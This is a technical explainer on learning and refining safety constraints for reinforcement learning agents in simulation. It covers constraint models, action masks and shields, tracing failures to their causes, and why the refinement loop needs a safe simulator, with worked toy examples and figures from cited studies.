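# Learning and Refining Safety Constraints for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Simulation

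## Why an agent's safety rules may have to be learned

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by taking actions and receiving numerical rewards for them. Engineers have applied it to games, robotics, data-centre cooling and healthcare, and more recently to fine-tuning large language models. In many of these settings, some actions are unacceptable whatever reward they earn, so designers can restrict the agent with a constraint model, an explicit set of rules for which states and actions are allowed. Experts often write these rules by hand, but handwritten rules are often incomplete or wrong. An alternative is to learn the rules, or at least correct them, from the agent's failures during practice in a simulator.

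### The reinforcement learning cycle

At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, for instance the position and speed of a robot, and selects an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, assigns a probability to every action in every state, and training adjusts these probabilities so that the agent collects as much reward as possible in the long run. More exactly, it maximises the expected value of the return

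$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Many tasks run in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state such as the exit of a maze, or a crash.

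Nothing in this cycle refers to safety. The agent begins by trying random actions and learns their effects from the resulting rewards, so it generally finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Spieker (2021) concludes in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that designers therefore cannot give such an agent hard rules at the outset and have no guarantee that it will behave safely after training. The agent will also act in states unlike any it met in training, without any signal that they are new.

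Training outside a simulator carries its own risks. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists self-driving car collisions and physical harm to equipment or workers as possible results of exploring new states and actions. Exploring more cautiously is only a partial solution. According to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it can keep an agent from discovering a better policy, even a safer one, since some actions look risky only because the agent has too little data about them.

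*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) measured how unsafe a reward-only agent becomes on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Every agent was trained for 500 million steps, and its final policy counted as safe if its cost, a tally of collisions, speeding and similar violations, averaged less than 25 per episode. PPO, a standard algorithm trained here on reward alone, was safe on 25% of the tasks at the easiest level, 12% at the middle level and none at the hardest. In one plotted navigation episode, the PPO agent drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained with a constraint-aware method went around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

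An obvious fix is to subtract the cost from the reward. In the same tests, this raised the share of safe policies to 50% overall, but the share ranged from 88% at the easiest level to 25% at the hardest. The agent trades off reward against cost, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the cost of a violation.

A reward may also be a poor stand-in for the designer's real goal. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) studied tutoring software, where student engagement is easy to reward because it is easy to measure. Of 16.2 million logged interactions on the Taiwanese platform Junyi Academy, 26.5% showed engagement without any gain in mastery. The figure was only 3.1% on a second platform, so the gap between engagement and mastery varies widely, but rewarding an agent for engagement would encourage it to widen that gap.

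### How a rule becomes a constraint

A constraint satisfaction problem is a general format for stating rules. It has a set of variables, a domain for each variable (the finite set of values it can take) and a set of constraints, each restricting which values some of the variables may take together. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and violates no constraint. *Constraint Acquisition* (Bessière, Koriche and colleagues, 2017) defines a constraint as a pair made up of the list of variables it concerns and the set of value combinations it accepts.

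To express a safety rule in this format, one lets some variables describe the state and others the action. A card game from Spieker's experiments shows how. The player has to place 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99, on four piles, two of which must rise and two fall. A card on a rising pile must be higher than the card beneath it, with one exception: it may be exactly ten lower. Let $p$ be the top card of a rising pile, which belongs to the state, and $q$ the card the agent wants to put there, which is the action. The constraint is

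$$q > p \quad \text{or} \quad q = p - 10.$$

With $p = 42$, a 43 or a 32 satisfies the constraint and a 35 violates it. During play the state fixes $p$, so a program only has to test the possible actions against the rule. With eight cards in the hand and four piles, that takes at most 32 tests.

Olukola and Rahimi's rule for tutoring software has the same shape. Their agent may present a concept $v$ only if the student's estimated mastery $K_t(u)$ of every prerequisite $u$ reaches a threshold $\theta_{\min}$, which gives the set of allowed actions

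$$\mathcal{A}_f(s_t) = \{\, a_v : K_t(u) \ge \theta_{\min} \text{ for every prerequisite } u \text{ of } v \,\}.$$

A student who has not mastered algebra gets no calculus exercises, however engaging they might be. The policy assigns probability zero to every action outside the allowed set, so the agent cannot break the rule during or after training. The protection is only as good as the estimate of mastery and the list of prerequisites, and someone has to supply both.

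### Hard rules and limits on total cost

Both examples are hard rules: a program checks them at each step, and no amount of reward excuses a violation. Research on safe reinforcement learning more often works with a looser requirement, the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary cycle a cost function $c(s,a)$, which puts a number on the harm of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a limit $\xi$ on the expected total. In the formulation that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as one of the most popular, the agent looks for the policy that solves

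$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_r^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_c^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi .$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode, and $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ are the discount factors for reward and cost.

The limit applies to an average over episodes, and averages can hide a good deal. Suppose the designer allows one violation per episode, with no discounting. A policy that commits none in 99 episodes and a hundred in the next one meets the limit. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, object to cost limits on this ground: even the best policy under such a limit can break the rule on individual runs. The hard version in Wachi and colleagues' survey requires instead that

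$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\, c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi \,\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

where $\xi$ is now a threshold for a single step.

Mathematically, one can rewrite a hard rule as a cost limit. *FISAR* (2020) describes how to do this by assigning a cost of 1 to each step that breaks the rule and 0 to every other step, summing the costs over a finite episode without discounting, and setting the limit to zero. Since no cost is negative, the average total cost can be zero only if violations have probability zero. Practical tests tend to use higher limits. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, the limit was 25. PPOLag stayed within it more often than any other method, on 96% of the tasks, but failed to reach high rewards.

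A hard rule that covers only the moment of failure comes too late. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has hit nothing yet, but no action can save it. Li and colleagues handle such cases by scoring a state by the worst violation that lies ahead when the agent acts as safely as it can:

$$V^{*}(s_0) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t),$$

where $h(s) > 0$ means that state $s$ violates the rule. If $V^{*}(s_0)$ is above zero, trouble is already unavoidable. A useful constraint model therefore has to forbid the action that leads into such a state, which may come several steps before the crash.

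### False permissions and false prohibitions

Hard rules and cost limits both assume that someone has correctly marked which states and actions are unsafe. A false permission occurs when the constraint model allows something unsafe. For example, if a speed limit of 50 km/h is the only rule, a driver may do 50 on sheet ice. A false prohibition occurs when the model forbids something safe. For example, a ban on crossing the solid centre line also stops a driver from steering round a fallen tree on an empty road.

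A small omission can cause either. A programmer who forgets the exception in the card game forbids playing a 32 on a 42, a legal move that is useful because it gives the pile more room. A dedicated constraint solver will not catch the mistake because, as Spieker notes, it guarantees correct results only if the model is correct.

Of the two errors, a false permission is easier to notice, because it can lead to a recorded failure. Under a false prohibition, the agent never takes the forbidden action, so the loss shows up at most as mediocre performance. Designers who guard against one error also tend to make the other more likely. Li and colleagues saw a similar tension between families of training methods when they tested them on simulated quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft. The method based on expected cost allowed more unsafe behaviour, while earlier methods based on the worst future violation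 tended to be more conservative.

### Spieker's two sources of a constraint model

Rules of this kind are hard to engineer by hand. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) gives this difficulty as a reason for the growing interest in learning them. Spieker had come to the question of learning constraints in 2021, while building agents that operate inside a constraint model. The model could act on the agent's observations, its choice of action, or the action it sent out.

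Spieker tried this on the card game and on a grid-world puzzle, in which the agent had to collect 16 different items without picking up a duplicate and then find the exit. In both, agents with a constraint model earned higher rewards than the same agents without one. The constraints were handwritten, and since both games had known rules, there was little room for error. The results therefore support using a good constraint model but don't show what happens with a flawed one.

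Spieker named two ways to obtain the model. The first is expert knowledge. Engineers analyse the causes of past errors and rule those situations out, or they write general rules against states and actions known to lead to unrecoverable errors. The second is iterative refinement. The agent acts under an initial set of rules, and when it gets into an unsafe situation, a constraint-learning step uses the states and actions that led there to revise the model. The agent then continues under the revised rules. Spieker required a safe simulation environment for this, because the initial rules cannot be expected to be safe.

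Spieker describes iterative refinement in one paragraph of the 2021 paper and did not test it. The paragraph contains no algorithm, and for the learning step it only refers to constraint acquisition. Spieker ends it with "We do not further consider this option in this work" and leaves the idea to future research. Near the end of the paper, Spieker returns to constraint acquisition with a somewhat different plan, in which a learner first derives a fixed set of rules from observed expert behaviour and the agent then trains under them.

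### Constraint acquisition, and what solvers call constraint learning

Constraint acquisition means learning a set of constraints from cases labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It was motivated by constraint programming, where many people can recognise a workable timetable but few can write down the constraints that define one. In Bessière and colleagues' account, a user labels the cases. The learner starts with the variables, their domains and a list of relations it may use, such as "less than or equal to", and looks for a set of constraints that accepts every acceptable case and rejects every unacceptable one. Several sets may fit, and together they are called the version space. In passive acquisition the learner uses only the cases it receives, whereas in active acquisition it can choose a case and ask for the label.

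The "user" can be a simulator instead of a person. Bessière and colleagues mention an earlier project that tried to learn constraints on the sequences of elementary operations that make up a valid robot action. A robot simulator labelled each action by whether it succeeded or failed. This is close to Spieker's idea, except that no reinforcement learning agent generated the cases. A simulator can also label as many cases as the learner needs, which a human expert would soon tire of doing.

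A learner can only find rules that its relations can express. In the card game, suppose the learner may use any combination of $p \le q$, $p \ne q$ and $p \ge q$. Its examples show that 50 on 42 and 32 on 42 are allowed, but 35 on 42 is not. The first example rules out $p \ge q$, the second rules out $p \le q$, and $p \ne q$ wrongly accepts the third. No model fits, so the learner needs a richer list of relations. Research on the general problem continues. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026), for instance, concerns learning from positive and negative example solutions.

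"Constraint learning" also has a separate meaning in programs that solve constraint satisfaction problems. Such a program typically assigns values to variables one at a time and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. Suppose it is scheduling exams and has placed history, maths and physics, but the slots given to maths and physics leave none for chemistry. A solver with constraint learning records that those two placements cannot go together, then skips every timetable that contains both. The recorded constraint follows from rules the solver already had, so it shortens the search without changing the set of solutions. It therefore cannot correct a false permission or a false prohibition.

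## The refinement loop, step by step

To run Spieker's iterative refinement, a system also has to decide which recorded action caused each failure and when to stop. With those decisions added, the loop looks like this:

```
M   = hand-written constraint model
pi  = untrained policy
log = empty

repeat:
    for each episode in a batch, in the simulator:
        at each step:
            choose an action with pi, restricted by M       # act
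            execute it in the simulator
            append state, proposed action, executed action
                and outcome to log                          # log
            update pi from the reward                       # train
    for each new failure in log:
        find the last action that could have avoided it
        label that state and action unsafe                  # label
    label the actions of failure-free episodes safe
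    M_new = constraints that fit the labelled cases         # learn
    M = M_new                                               # update
until the stopping test succeeds                            # stop
return M, pi
```

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the constraint model restricts the agent's actions. The outer loop revises the constraint model after each batch of episodes. The policy carries over between rounds, so the agent does not go back to random actions whenever the rules change.

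The example for each step is a small robot driving towards an obstacle $d$ cells away. It has enough battery to move $b$ more cells and must choose $m$, the number of cells to move next. Each variable is a whole number from 1 to 4, so there are 64 possible cases $(d,m,b)$. An engineer has written one rule, $d \ge m$, which forbids the robot from moving further than the distance to the obstacle. The rule allows 40 of the 64 cases.

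### Acting under the current model

Spieker describes three ways to apply a constraint model while the agent acts. One is an observation mask, which changes the state before the agent receives it to hide the parts that could lead to a forbidden action. The mask changes as little as possible, because an agent that receives a heavily altered state may choose an action that doesn't suit the real state. In the card game, a card that fits on none of the four piles appears to the agent as an empty slot.

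In action replacement, a program steps in after the agent has chosen an action. If the model forbids that action, the program substitutes a default action or the closest allowed one. The agent isn't told about the substitution, so it may keep proposing the same forbidden action, and it credits its own choice with the reward from the substitute.

An action mask applies inside the policy, before the agent chooses. It multiplies the score of each action by a number, in the simplest case 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting policy as

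$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)},$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if the action is allowed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The denominator rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot is two cells from the obstacle and its policy assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to moves of one, two, three and four cells. The rule $d \ge m$ allows only moves of one or two cells. An action mask rescales their probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing every forbidden move with the closest allowed one gives 0.1 and 0.9, and replacing it with a random allowed move gives 0.4 and 0.6. Krasowski and colleagues point out that substituting the closest safe action makes an agent explore the edge of the allowed set more than its interior. This could be an advantage in a refinement loop, because a move of two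 cells takes the robot into the obstacle, and the method that picks that move most often would expose the flaw in the rule soonest.

Training has to take the mask into account as well. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) justified masking theoretically for algorithms such as PPO and found that it matters more as the number of invalid actions grows. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a study of agents for a real-time strategy game, compared computing a masked policy's update from the masked probabilities with computing it as if there had been no mask. Earlier work had found little difference between the two in simple tasks, but in the full game the update based on masked probabilities was clearly better.

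### Spieker's experiments with the three methods

Spieker tested all three methods, along with an agent that had no constraint model, on the card game and the grid-world puzzle. Every agent used PPO with the same training settings, except that the shape of the neural network differed between the games. Each result is an average over 10 training runs.

In the card game, the agent gained 0.1 for a valid move, lost 0.1 for an invalid one, and at the end gained a reward equal to the number of cards it had played. The action mask did best, leading from the start and levelling off sooner than the others during the 50 million frames of training. With this mask, the agent could pick only valid moves, so it could focus on learning strategy instead of the rules. The observation mask helped least, although it still beat the agent without constraints. It can hide a card only if no pile accepts it, so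 it can't show that a card fits on some piles but not others, as most cards do.

The ranking was different in the grid world. The agent had to explore four connected rooms while seeing only the tiles near it, and picking up a duplicate item cost it 1 point and ended the episode. The observation mask displayed duplicates as walls. Action replacement turned the agent to the right when it was about to step onto a duplicate, and the action mask disabled the pick-up action unless a new item lay directly ahead. The observation mask reached the highest reward, followed by the action mask and then action replacement. Spieker attributes this to the action mask taking effect only once the agent stands in front of an item, so the agent can still waste steps walking towards a duplicate. With the observation mask, the agent had no reason to walk towards duplicates because it saw them as walls. The agent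 improved faster early on with the action mask, because with the observation mask it first had to learn that it could not walk through walls.

On other tasks, a different method has worked best. Krasowski and colleagues compared action replacement, projection onto the closest safe action, and masking on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, and found that replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. The best method seems to depend on whether the constraint concerns something the agent sees from a distance or something it does at a particular moment.

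Both games used fixed, handwritten rules, so the experiments cover only the acting step of the loop. If the model wrongly treats a harmless item as unsafe, an observation mask shows the item to the agent as a wall. The agent then has no reason to approach it, so the log will contain little about what the agent would have done if it had seen the item.

### Logging the proposed and the executed action

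After a batch of episodes, the robot's log contains four moves:

| $d$ | $m$ | $b$ | Outcome | Allowed by $d \ge m$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | safe | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | safe | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | collision | yes, since $2 \ge 2$ |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | flat battery | yes, since $4 \ge 3$ |

The rule allowed both failures, so both are false permissions. In the collision, the robot moved exactly its distance from the obstacle, which the rule allowed because the engineer wrote $\ge$ where it should have been $>$. The battery went flat because the robot tried to move three cells with enough charge for two, which the rule allowed because it does not include $b$.

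The $m$ in this table has to be the move the robot executed. Suppose the robot is two cells from the obstacle and proposes a move of three, but a program replaces it with a move of one, which ends safely. If the log kept only the proposal, $(2,3,3)$ would appear as a safe case, and a learner could infer that the robot may drive through obstacles. If the replacement were a move of two, the robot would crash, and the crash would be logged under the move of three. The model already forbids that move, so the learner would have nothing to correct, and the dangerous move of two would remain allowed.

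The policy, however, may need the proposed action. PPO improves a policy by comparing how likely the new and old versions are to choose an action, which assumes that the old version chose it. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect algorithms like PPO, which learn from their own latest choices, to do better when they train on the proposed action and the reward that followed. Algorithms that can learn from stored experience of any origin can use the executed action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, which estimates future reward, on the executed action too, because it would otherwise link outcomes to actions the agent never took.

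Recent systems record both the policy's proposed action and the filtered safe one. *CBF-RL* (2025) stores them side by side in each transition and lowers the reward whenever the filter intervenes, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself. Krasowski and colleagues also found that such a penalty improved training in their experiments. In *FAITH* (2026), which includes experiments on humanoid robots, PPO updates the task policy using the proposed actions, while the safety critic and the filter learn from a replay buffer. One action entry is enough with an action mask, because the proposed and executed actions are always the same, but if the mask alters observations, the true state must also be logged next to the altered one.

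Keeping the rejected proposals also helps refinement by showing which prohibitions are worth testing. If the agent keeps proposing an action that the model forbids, the action may be dangerous but look rewarding, or the prohibition may be wrong. The log alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The log should also include safe cases, because a learner given only failures could fit its data by forbidding everything. It should keep old failures too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes how a safety predictor can forget earlier kinds of failure when the policy improves and the new training data are mostly safe cases. Its remedy is to store safe and unsafe transitions separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each.

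### Tracing a failure to its cause

Each of the robot's two failures happened during the move that caused it. The collision was avoidable at that moment, since the log includes a safe one-cell move from the same state, $(2,1,3)$. In general, an earlier action may cause the failure.

A cart that can change its speed by at most 1 per step is nine cells from a wall and moving at speed 3. It accelerates to 4, which leaves five cells. It then brakes to 3, leaving two cells, and brakes again to 2, which takes it into the wall. A program that labels the last action before the crash would mark braking as unsafe, although braking was the best thing the cart could do. The mistake was accelerating two steps earlier.

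Replaying the episode from saved states shows when the crash became unavoidable. With two cells left and a speed of 3, the cart can continue at 2, 3 or 4, and all three end in a crash. One step earlier, with five cells left and a speed of 4, it can continue at 3, 4 or 5. Speed 5 hits the wall at once, and the other two lead to states where every option ends in a crash. From the first state, with nine cells left, the cart can hold its speed at 3, then slow to 2, 1 and 0, and stop three cells short. That is the last state from which it could have avoided the crash, so the program labels accelerating there as the unsafe action. It should leave the two later braking actions out of the log, or a learner might conclude that braking near walls is dangerous.

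In robotics, the states in which the cart could no longer avoid failure are called inevitable collision states. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines one as a state from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls such states bad states, and defines a boundary state as one from which failure is still avoidable but at least one action can lead into a bad state. Its testing method finds boundary states by searching through a game of Super Mario Bros. It tries one action after another, and when it reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries the alternatives. If every alternative from a state fails, it backs up further.

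A program can use binary search to find the last step at which the agent could still have avoided failure. In a simulator without randomness, if the agent could still have avoided failure at step 500, it could also have done so from any earlier step by repeating its recorded actions up to step 500. The program can therefore start in the middle of the episode and halve the remaining interval after each test, so an episode of 1,000 steps requires only about ten restart points.

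Each restart still requires a search for an escape, and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. With four actions and ten steps, there are about a million. In practice a program will try only some of them, perhaps those a cautious backup policy would choose, and may miss an escape. If it does, it places the mistake too early, labelling a harmless action unsafe and leaving the harmful one unlabelled.

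Random outcomes cause further trouble, since an action that went well once may fail the next time. *Search-Based Testing* repeats each action often enough to observe even rare outcomes. To observe an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$, it takes

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions, rounded up. For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$ this comes to 22 repetitions of every action in every state that the search visits.

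Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, use a cheaper method to repair the failures of simulated drivers, most of which are cars that wait too long for a gap and run out of time. During training, their program regularly saves the full state of the simulator, along with the memory of every simulated driver. After a failure it consults the critic's estimates of how well the failed driver was doing at each saved state. If $V_{\max}$ is the highest estimate in a window before the failure and $V_f$ the estimate at the failure itself, it computes a threshold

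$$V_{\text{thr}} = V_{\max} - \rho\,(V_{\max} - V_f),$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1, and restarts from the latest saved state whose estimate reaches it. With $V_{\max} = 0.9$, $V_f = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. A restart too close to the failure can no longer change the outcome, whereas one long before it no longer isolates the decision that mattered. From the chosen state, the same policy tries again in driving styles that range from cautious to aggressive. A successful retry counts only if it causes no new or earlier accident for another car and succeeds again under fresh random draws.

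Wei and colleagues use the retries to train the policy and do not derive rules from them. A refinement loop could use the same procedure to narrow the search, but the critic's estimate of where things went wrong is a guess. Showing that failure had become unavoidable would take further restarts.

Saving states also takes memory. *Time manipulation technique for speeding up reinforcement learning in simulations* (2009) describes an early method that rewinds a simulation after each failure, and suggests deleting some of the older saved states, such as every other one. If the simulator is deterministic, a program can recover a deleted state by replaying the recorded actions from the nearest earlier saved state.

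How far back to look is a separate decision, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives some idea of how much it can matter. Brorholt and colleagues trained agents under a shield, a program that blocks actions too likely to lead to a failure within a set number of steps (the lookahead). In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip at any of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or less, the final policy took the dangerous road and had a 40.1% probability of an unsafe episode, compared with zero for a lookahead of 100 steps or more.

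In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the probability of an unsafe episode from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

The choice of road also shows a limit of labelling an action unsafe only when failure has become certain. An agent on the dangerous road may still arrive safely, so this rule never labels choosing that road unsafe. Where outcomes are random, the designer has to set an acceptable level of risk. Brorholt and colleagues normally allowed an action only if the agent could then stay safe with at least 95% probability.

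### Learning from the labelled cases and updating the model

The learner now needs constraints that accept $(4,2,3)$ and $(2,1,3)$ and reject $(2,2,3)$ and $(4,3,2)$. The simplest way is to keep a list of forbidden cases. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes such a system, ShieldPPO, which stores every state-action pair that proved catastrophic in a table and never allows the agent to repeat it.

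The ShieldPPO experiments used a grid in which lava occasionally covers some tiles. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. With a single agent, ShieldPPO was the only method to converge to the best policy. Plain PPO mostly learned to stand still, apparently because it repeated the same heavily penalized mistakes until it learned to avoid moving at all. Every method except ShieldPPO repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Ten agents sharing one table converged about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

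In the experiment, the environment told the agent which action was catastrophic, so the agent did not have to work this out. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that a simulator run backward, or human experts, could supply this information in practice. Their table also cannot generalise, so a robot that has recorded the collision at $(2,2,3)$ could still crash at $(2,2,4)$, with one more cell of charge, and at $(3,3,3)$, one cell further away. A learner that produces rules, such as the constraint acquisition methods discussed later, can rule out all of these collisions at once, but it can also rule out safe actions.

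Even a correct revision can leave the robot stuck. If the learner replaces $d \ge m$ with $d > m$, a robot one cell from the obstacle has no allowed move, because the smallest possible move is one cell. The robot can easily reach this position, as it does in the safe case $(2,1,3)$. The system therefore needs a default action, such as turning to face another way, for states with no allowed move. Shperberg and colleagues include a default policy for this purpose. When no action meets its safety threshold, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows the safest available action and any that are nearly as safe.

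### The blind spot for false prohibitions

The loop corrects the model with evidence from the agent's own actions, so it gathers none about the actions that the model forbids. Suppose the learner reacts to the robot's flat battery by banning long moves and returns the model

$$d > m \quad \text{and} \quad m \le 2.$$

This model fits all four cases in the log, but it contains errors of both kinds. It allows $(4,2,1)$, a move of two cells with only enough charge for one. The robot will eventually try this, run out of charge and add an unsafe record to the log, and the learner can then revise the model. The model also forbids $(4,3,4)$, a move of three cells with four cells of space and a full battery, which is safe. The robot will never try a forbidden move, so no safe case with a move of three will enter the log, and a model that keeps the ban will continue to fit the data.

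Statisticians call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces it to an example by Helmbold and colleagues in which a learner sorts apples by appearance and can tell whether an apple is good only by tasting it. If the learner wrongly rejects a certain kind of apple, it never tastes one and never discovers the error. One remedy is to taste some of the rejected apples at random. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this remedy to a program that predicts when an easily available source of advice will disagree with an expert. Without the remedy, the program would learn of its errors only when it had predicted a disagreement.

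The problem also arises in systems that learn about safety without explicit rules. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the stored experience comes from a policy trained only to stay safe, which may never grasp the bag it is supposed to handle. The critic then has almost no data on dragging the bag along the table, although it will have to evaluate such actions once the robot is deployed.

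Brorholt and colleagues showed this effect in experiments. Their shield starts out strict because it has little data, so it blocks untested actions along with dangerous ones. They compared agents that always had to respect the shield with agents that ignored it during the 5% of the time they spent exploring randomly. In some tasks this made no significant difference, because the first route the shield permitted was good enough. In two of the five tasks, agents that always respected the shield failed to find better routes. Stricter shields did not always make the final policy safer either. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, they sometimes kept the agent on an imperfect route it had found early, leaving a safer one unexplored.

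A milder remedy is to treat untried actions as allowed. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) relearn a shield while the agent trains. They found that early in training, when a standard learning algorithm had seen little of the environment, it often classed safe actions as unsafe and so prevented necessary exploration. They changed the algorithm to treat two situations as similar only if a long stretch of recorded behaviour supports this, and they made the shield permit actions the agent has never taken.

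This works for actions without any record, but it does not remove a ban that a learner has inferred from other cases, like the ban on long moves. To remove such a ban, the loop has to execute a forbidden action occasionally. This does little harm in a simulator. The loop could restore the state in which the robot proposed a forbidden move, execute the move and record what happens. A later section discusses how to choose these tests well.

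### Continuing training under changed rules

When the learner changes the rules, the agent's experience changes too. After $d \ge m$ becomes $d > m$, the robot stops one cell short of the obstacle instead of driving into it from two cells away, and it may have little practice continuing from there. An action mask adds to the difficulty if the policy has put most of its probability on a move that the new model forbids, because the mask shifts that probability to moves the policy has hardly learned to distinguish.

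In three of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, rewards dropped after the first update of the shield, at 1,000 episodes, and then recovered as the policy adapted. More frequent updates disrupt the agent more often but leave it under outdated rules for less time, and none of the tested schedules suited every task. In one navigation task, updating every 500 episodes gave a final reward of 84.78, compared with 54.40 for every 1,500. In another, updating every 1,500 episodes did better, with a final reward of 6.17 compared with -10.46 for every 500.

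Repeated revision can help an agent learn despite the disruption. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, ran a loop close to the one Spieker proposed, with 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes on each of 24 slippery grids with pits. After every round, their program used all the episodes so far to learn a model of how the environment behaves, then built a new shield from that model. On several of the larger grids where the direct route led past the pits, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents needed roughly twice as many. On the two largest, the unshielded agents still failed to reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. The shield made hardly any difference where the best routes stayed further from the pits.

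Tappler and colleagues gave their system the safety rule, "never enter a pit", so it only had to learn which actions risk breaking that rule. A constraint learner such as Spieker's may have to discover the rule as well. The results from Tappler and colleagues therefore show that an agent can keep learning while its restrictions change, but not that the revised restrictions would converge to the right ones if nobody had stated the rule.

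Each revision to the rules also changes the learner's data by steering the agent away from some states and towards others. The log therefore contains many cases near the agent's current route and few elsewhere. The number of failures may fall because the rules have improved, or because the agent has settled on a route where the remaining errors do not matter. Those errors may matter again if the agent's task or starting point changes.

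### Deciding when to stop

Most of the systems described here stop after a fixed amount of training, such as the 30 rounds used by Tappler and colleagues. A designer could also stop once several rounds have produced no new unsafe records, but this alone is weak evidence that the constraints are adequate. It does not identify false prohibitions and provides little information about states the agent rarely visits. Deciding properly when to stop requires separate tests, which a later section covers.

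Stopping also changes how the system should treat cases it knows nothing about. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves safety unchanged, so that the agent can explore freely. For the final shield, they propose assuming that an untried action breaks the rule. The same choice arises when several sets of constraints fit the robot's log. A permissive set is more useful in the simulator, where the robot's next failure helps to correct it, while a strict set is safer for a robot about to leave the simulator.

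## Why the loop needs a safe simulator

Spieker required a safe simulator because the refinement loop starts from rules that may be unsafe. The loop also needs failures to learn from, and these have to happen where they do no harm.

A learner that starts with very strict rules would still need a safe simulator, because it could find out which rules are necessary only by relaxing them and risking a failure. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) similarly note that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states. They compare the solution to how children learn to walk, by falling in places where a fall does little damage.

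Besides simulation, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest practising with a person present or with a slow-moving robot, or using records of past incidents such as car accidents. Accident records contain unsafe cases, but the agent can't go back and try a different action in them. Slow practice misses failures that occur only at speed, and any practice on a real machine takes a long time. In *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025), a two-armed mobile robot practised for 10 million steps in simulation. The real robot takes about ten steps a second, so the same practice would have taken it more than eleven days without a break.

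### What the simulator must provide

After each failure, the simulator has to return the agent to a starting state without anyone picking up or repairing a robot. The loop run by Tappler and colleagues needed 30,000 resets on every grid. Resetting the task is still a bottleneck on physical robots, and Hu and colleagues list automating it as future work.

The loop also has to restart episodes partway through, to find the last avoidable mistake and to try out actions that the model forbids. A saved state must include everything that affects what happens next, such as speeds, the agent's memory and the state of the random number generator. If a program saved only positions, a cart that was speeding towards a wall would restart at rest, and a state in which a crash was unavoidable would look safe. With complete saved states, the simulator can also serve as the oracle for tests that the learner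 chooses, which a later section covers.

Failure detection has to cover every kind of failure that matters, because the loop labels actions safe when their episode has no detected failure. Suppose the small robot's simulator reports collisions but not flat batteries. If the robot tries to move three cells with enough charge for two, the log records that case, $(4,3,2)$, as safe. This is worse than leaving the case out, because the correct rule, $b \ge m$, rejects it, so the learner will discard that rule for contradicting the log.

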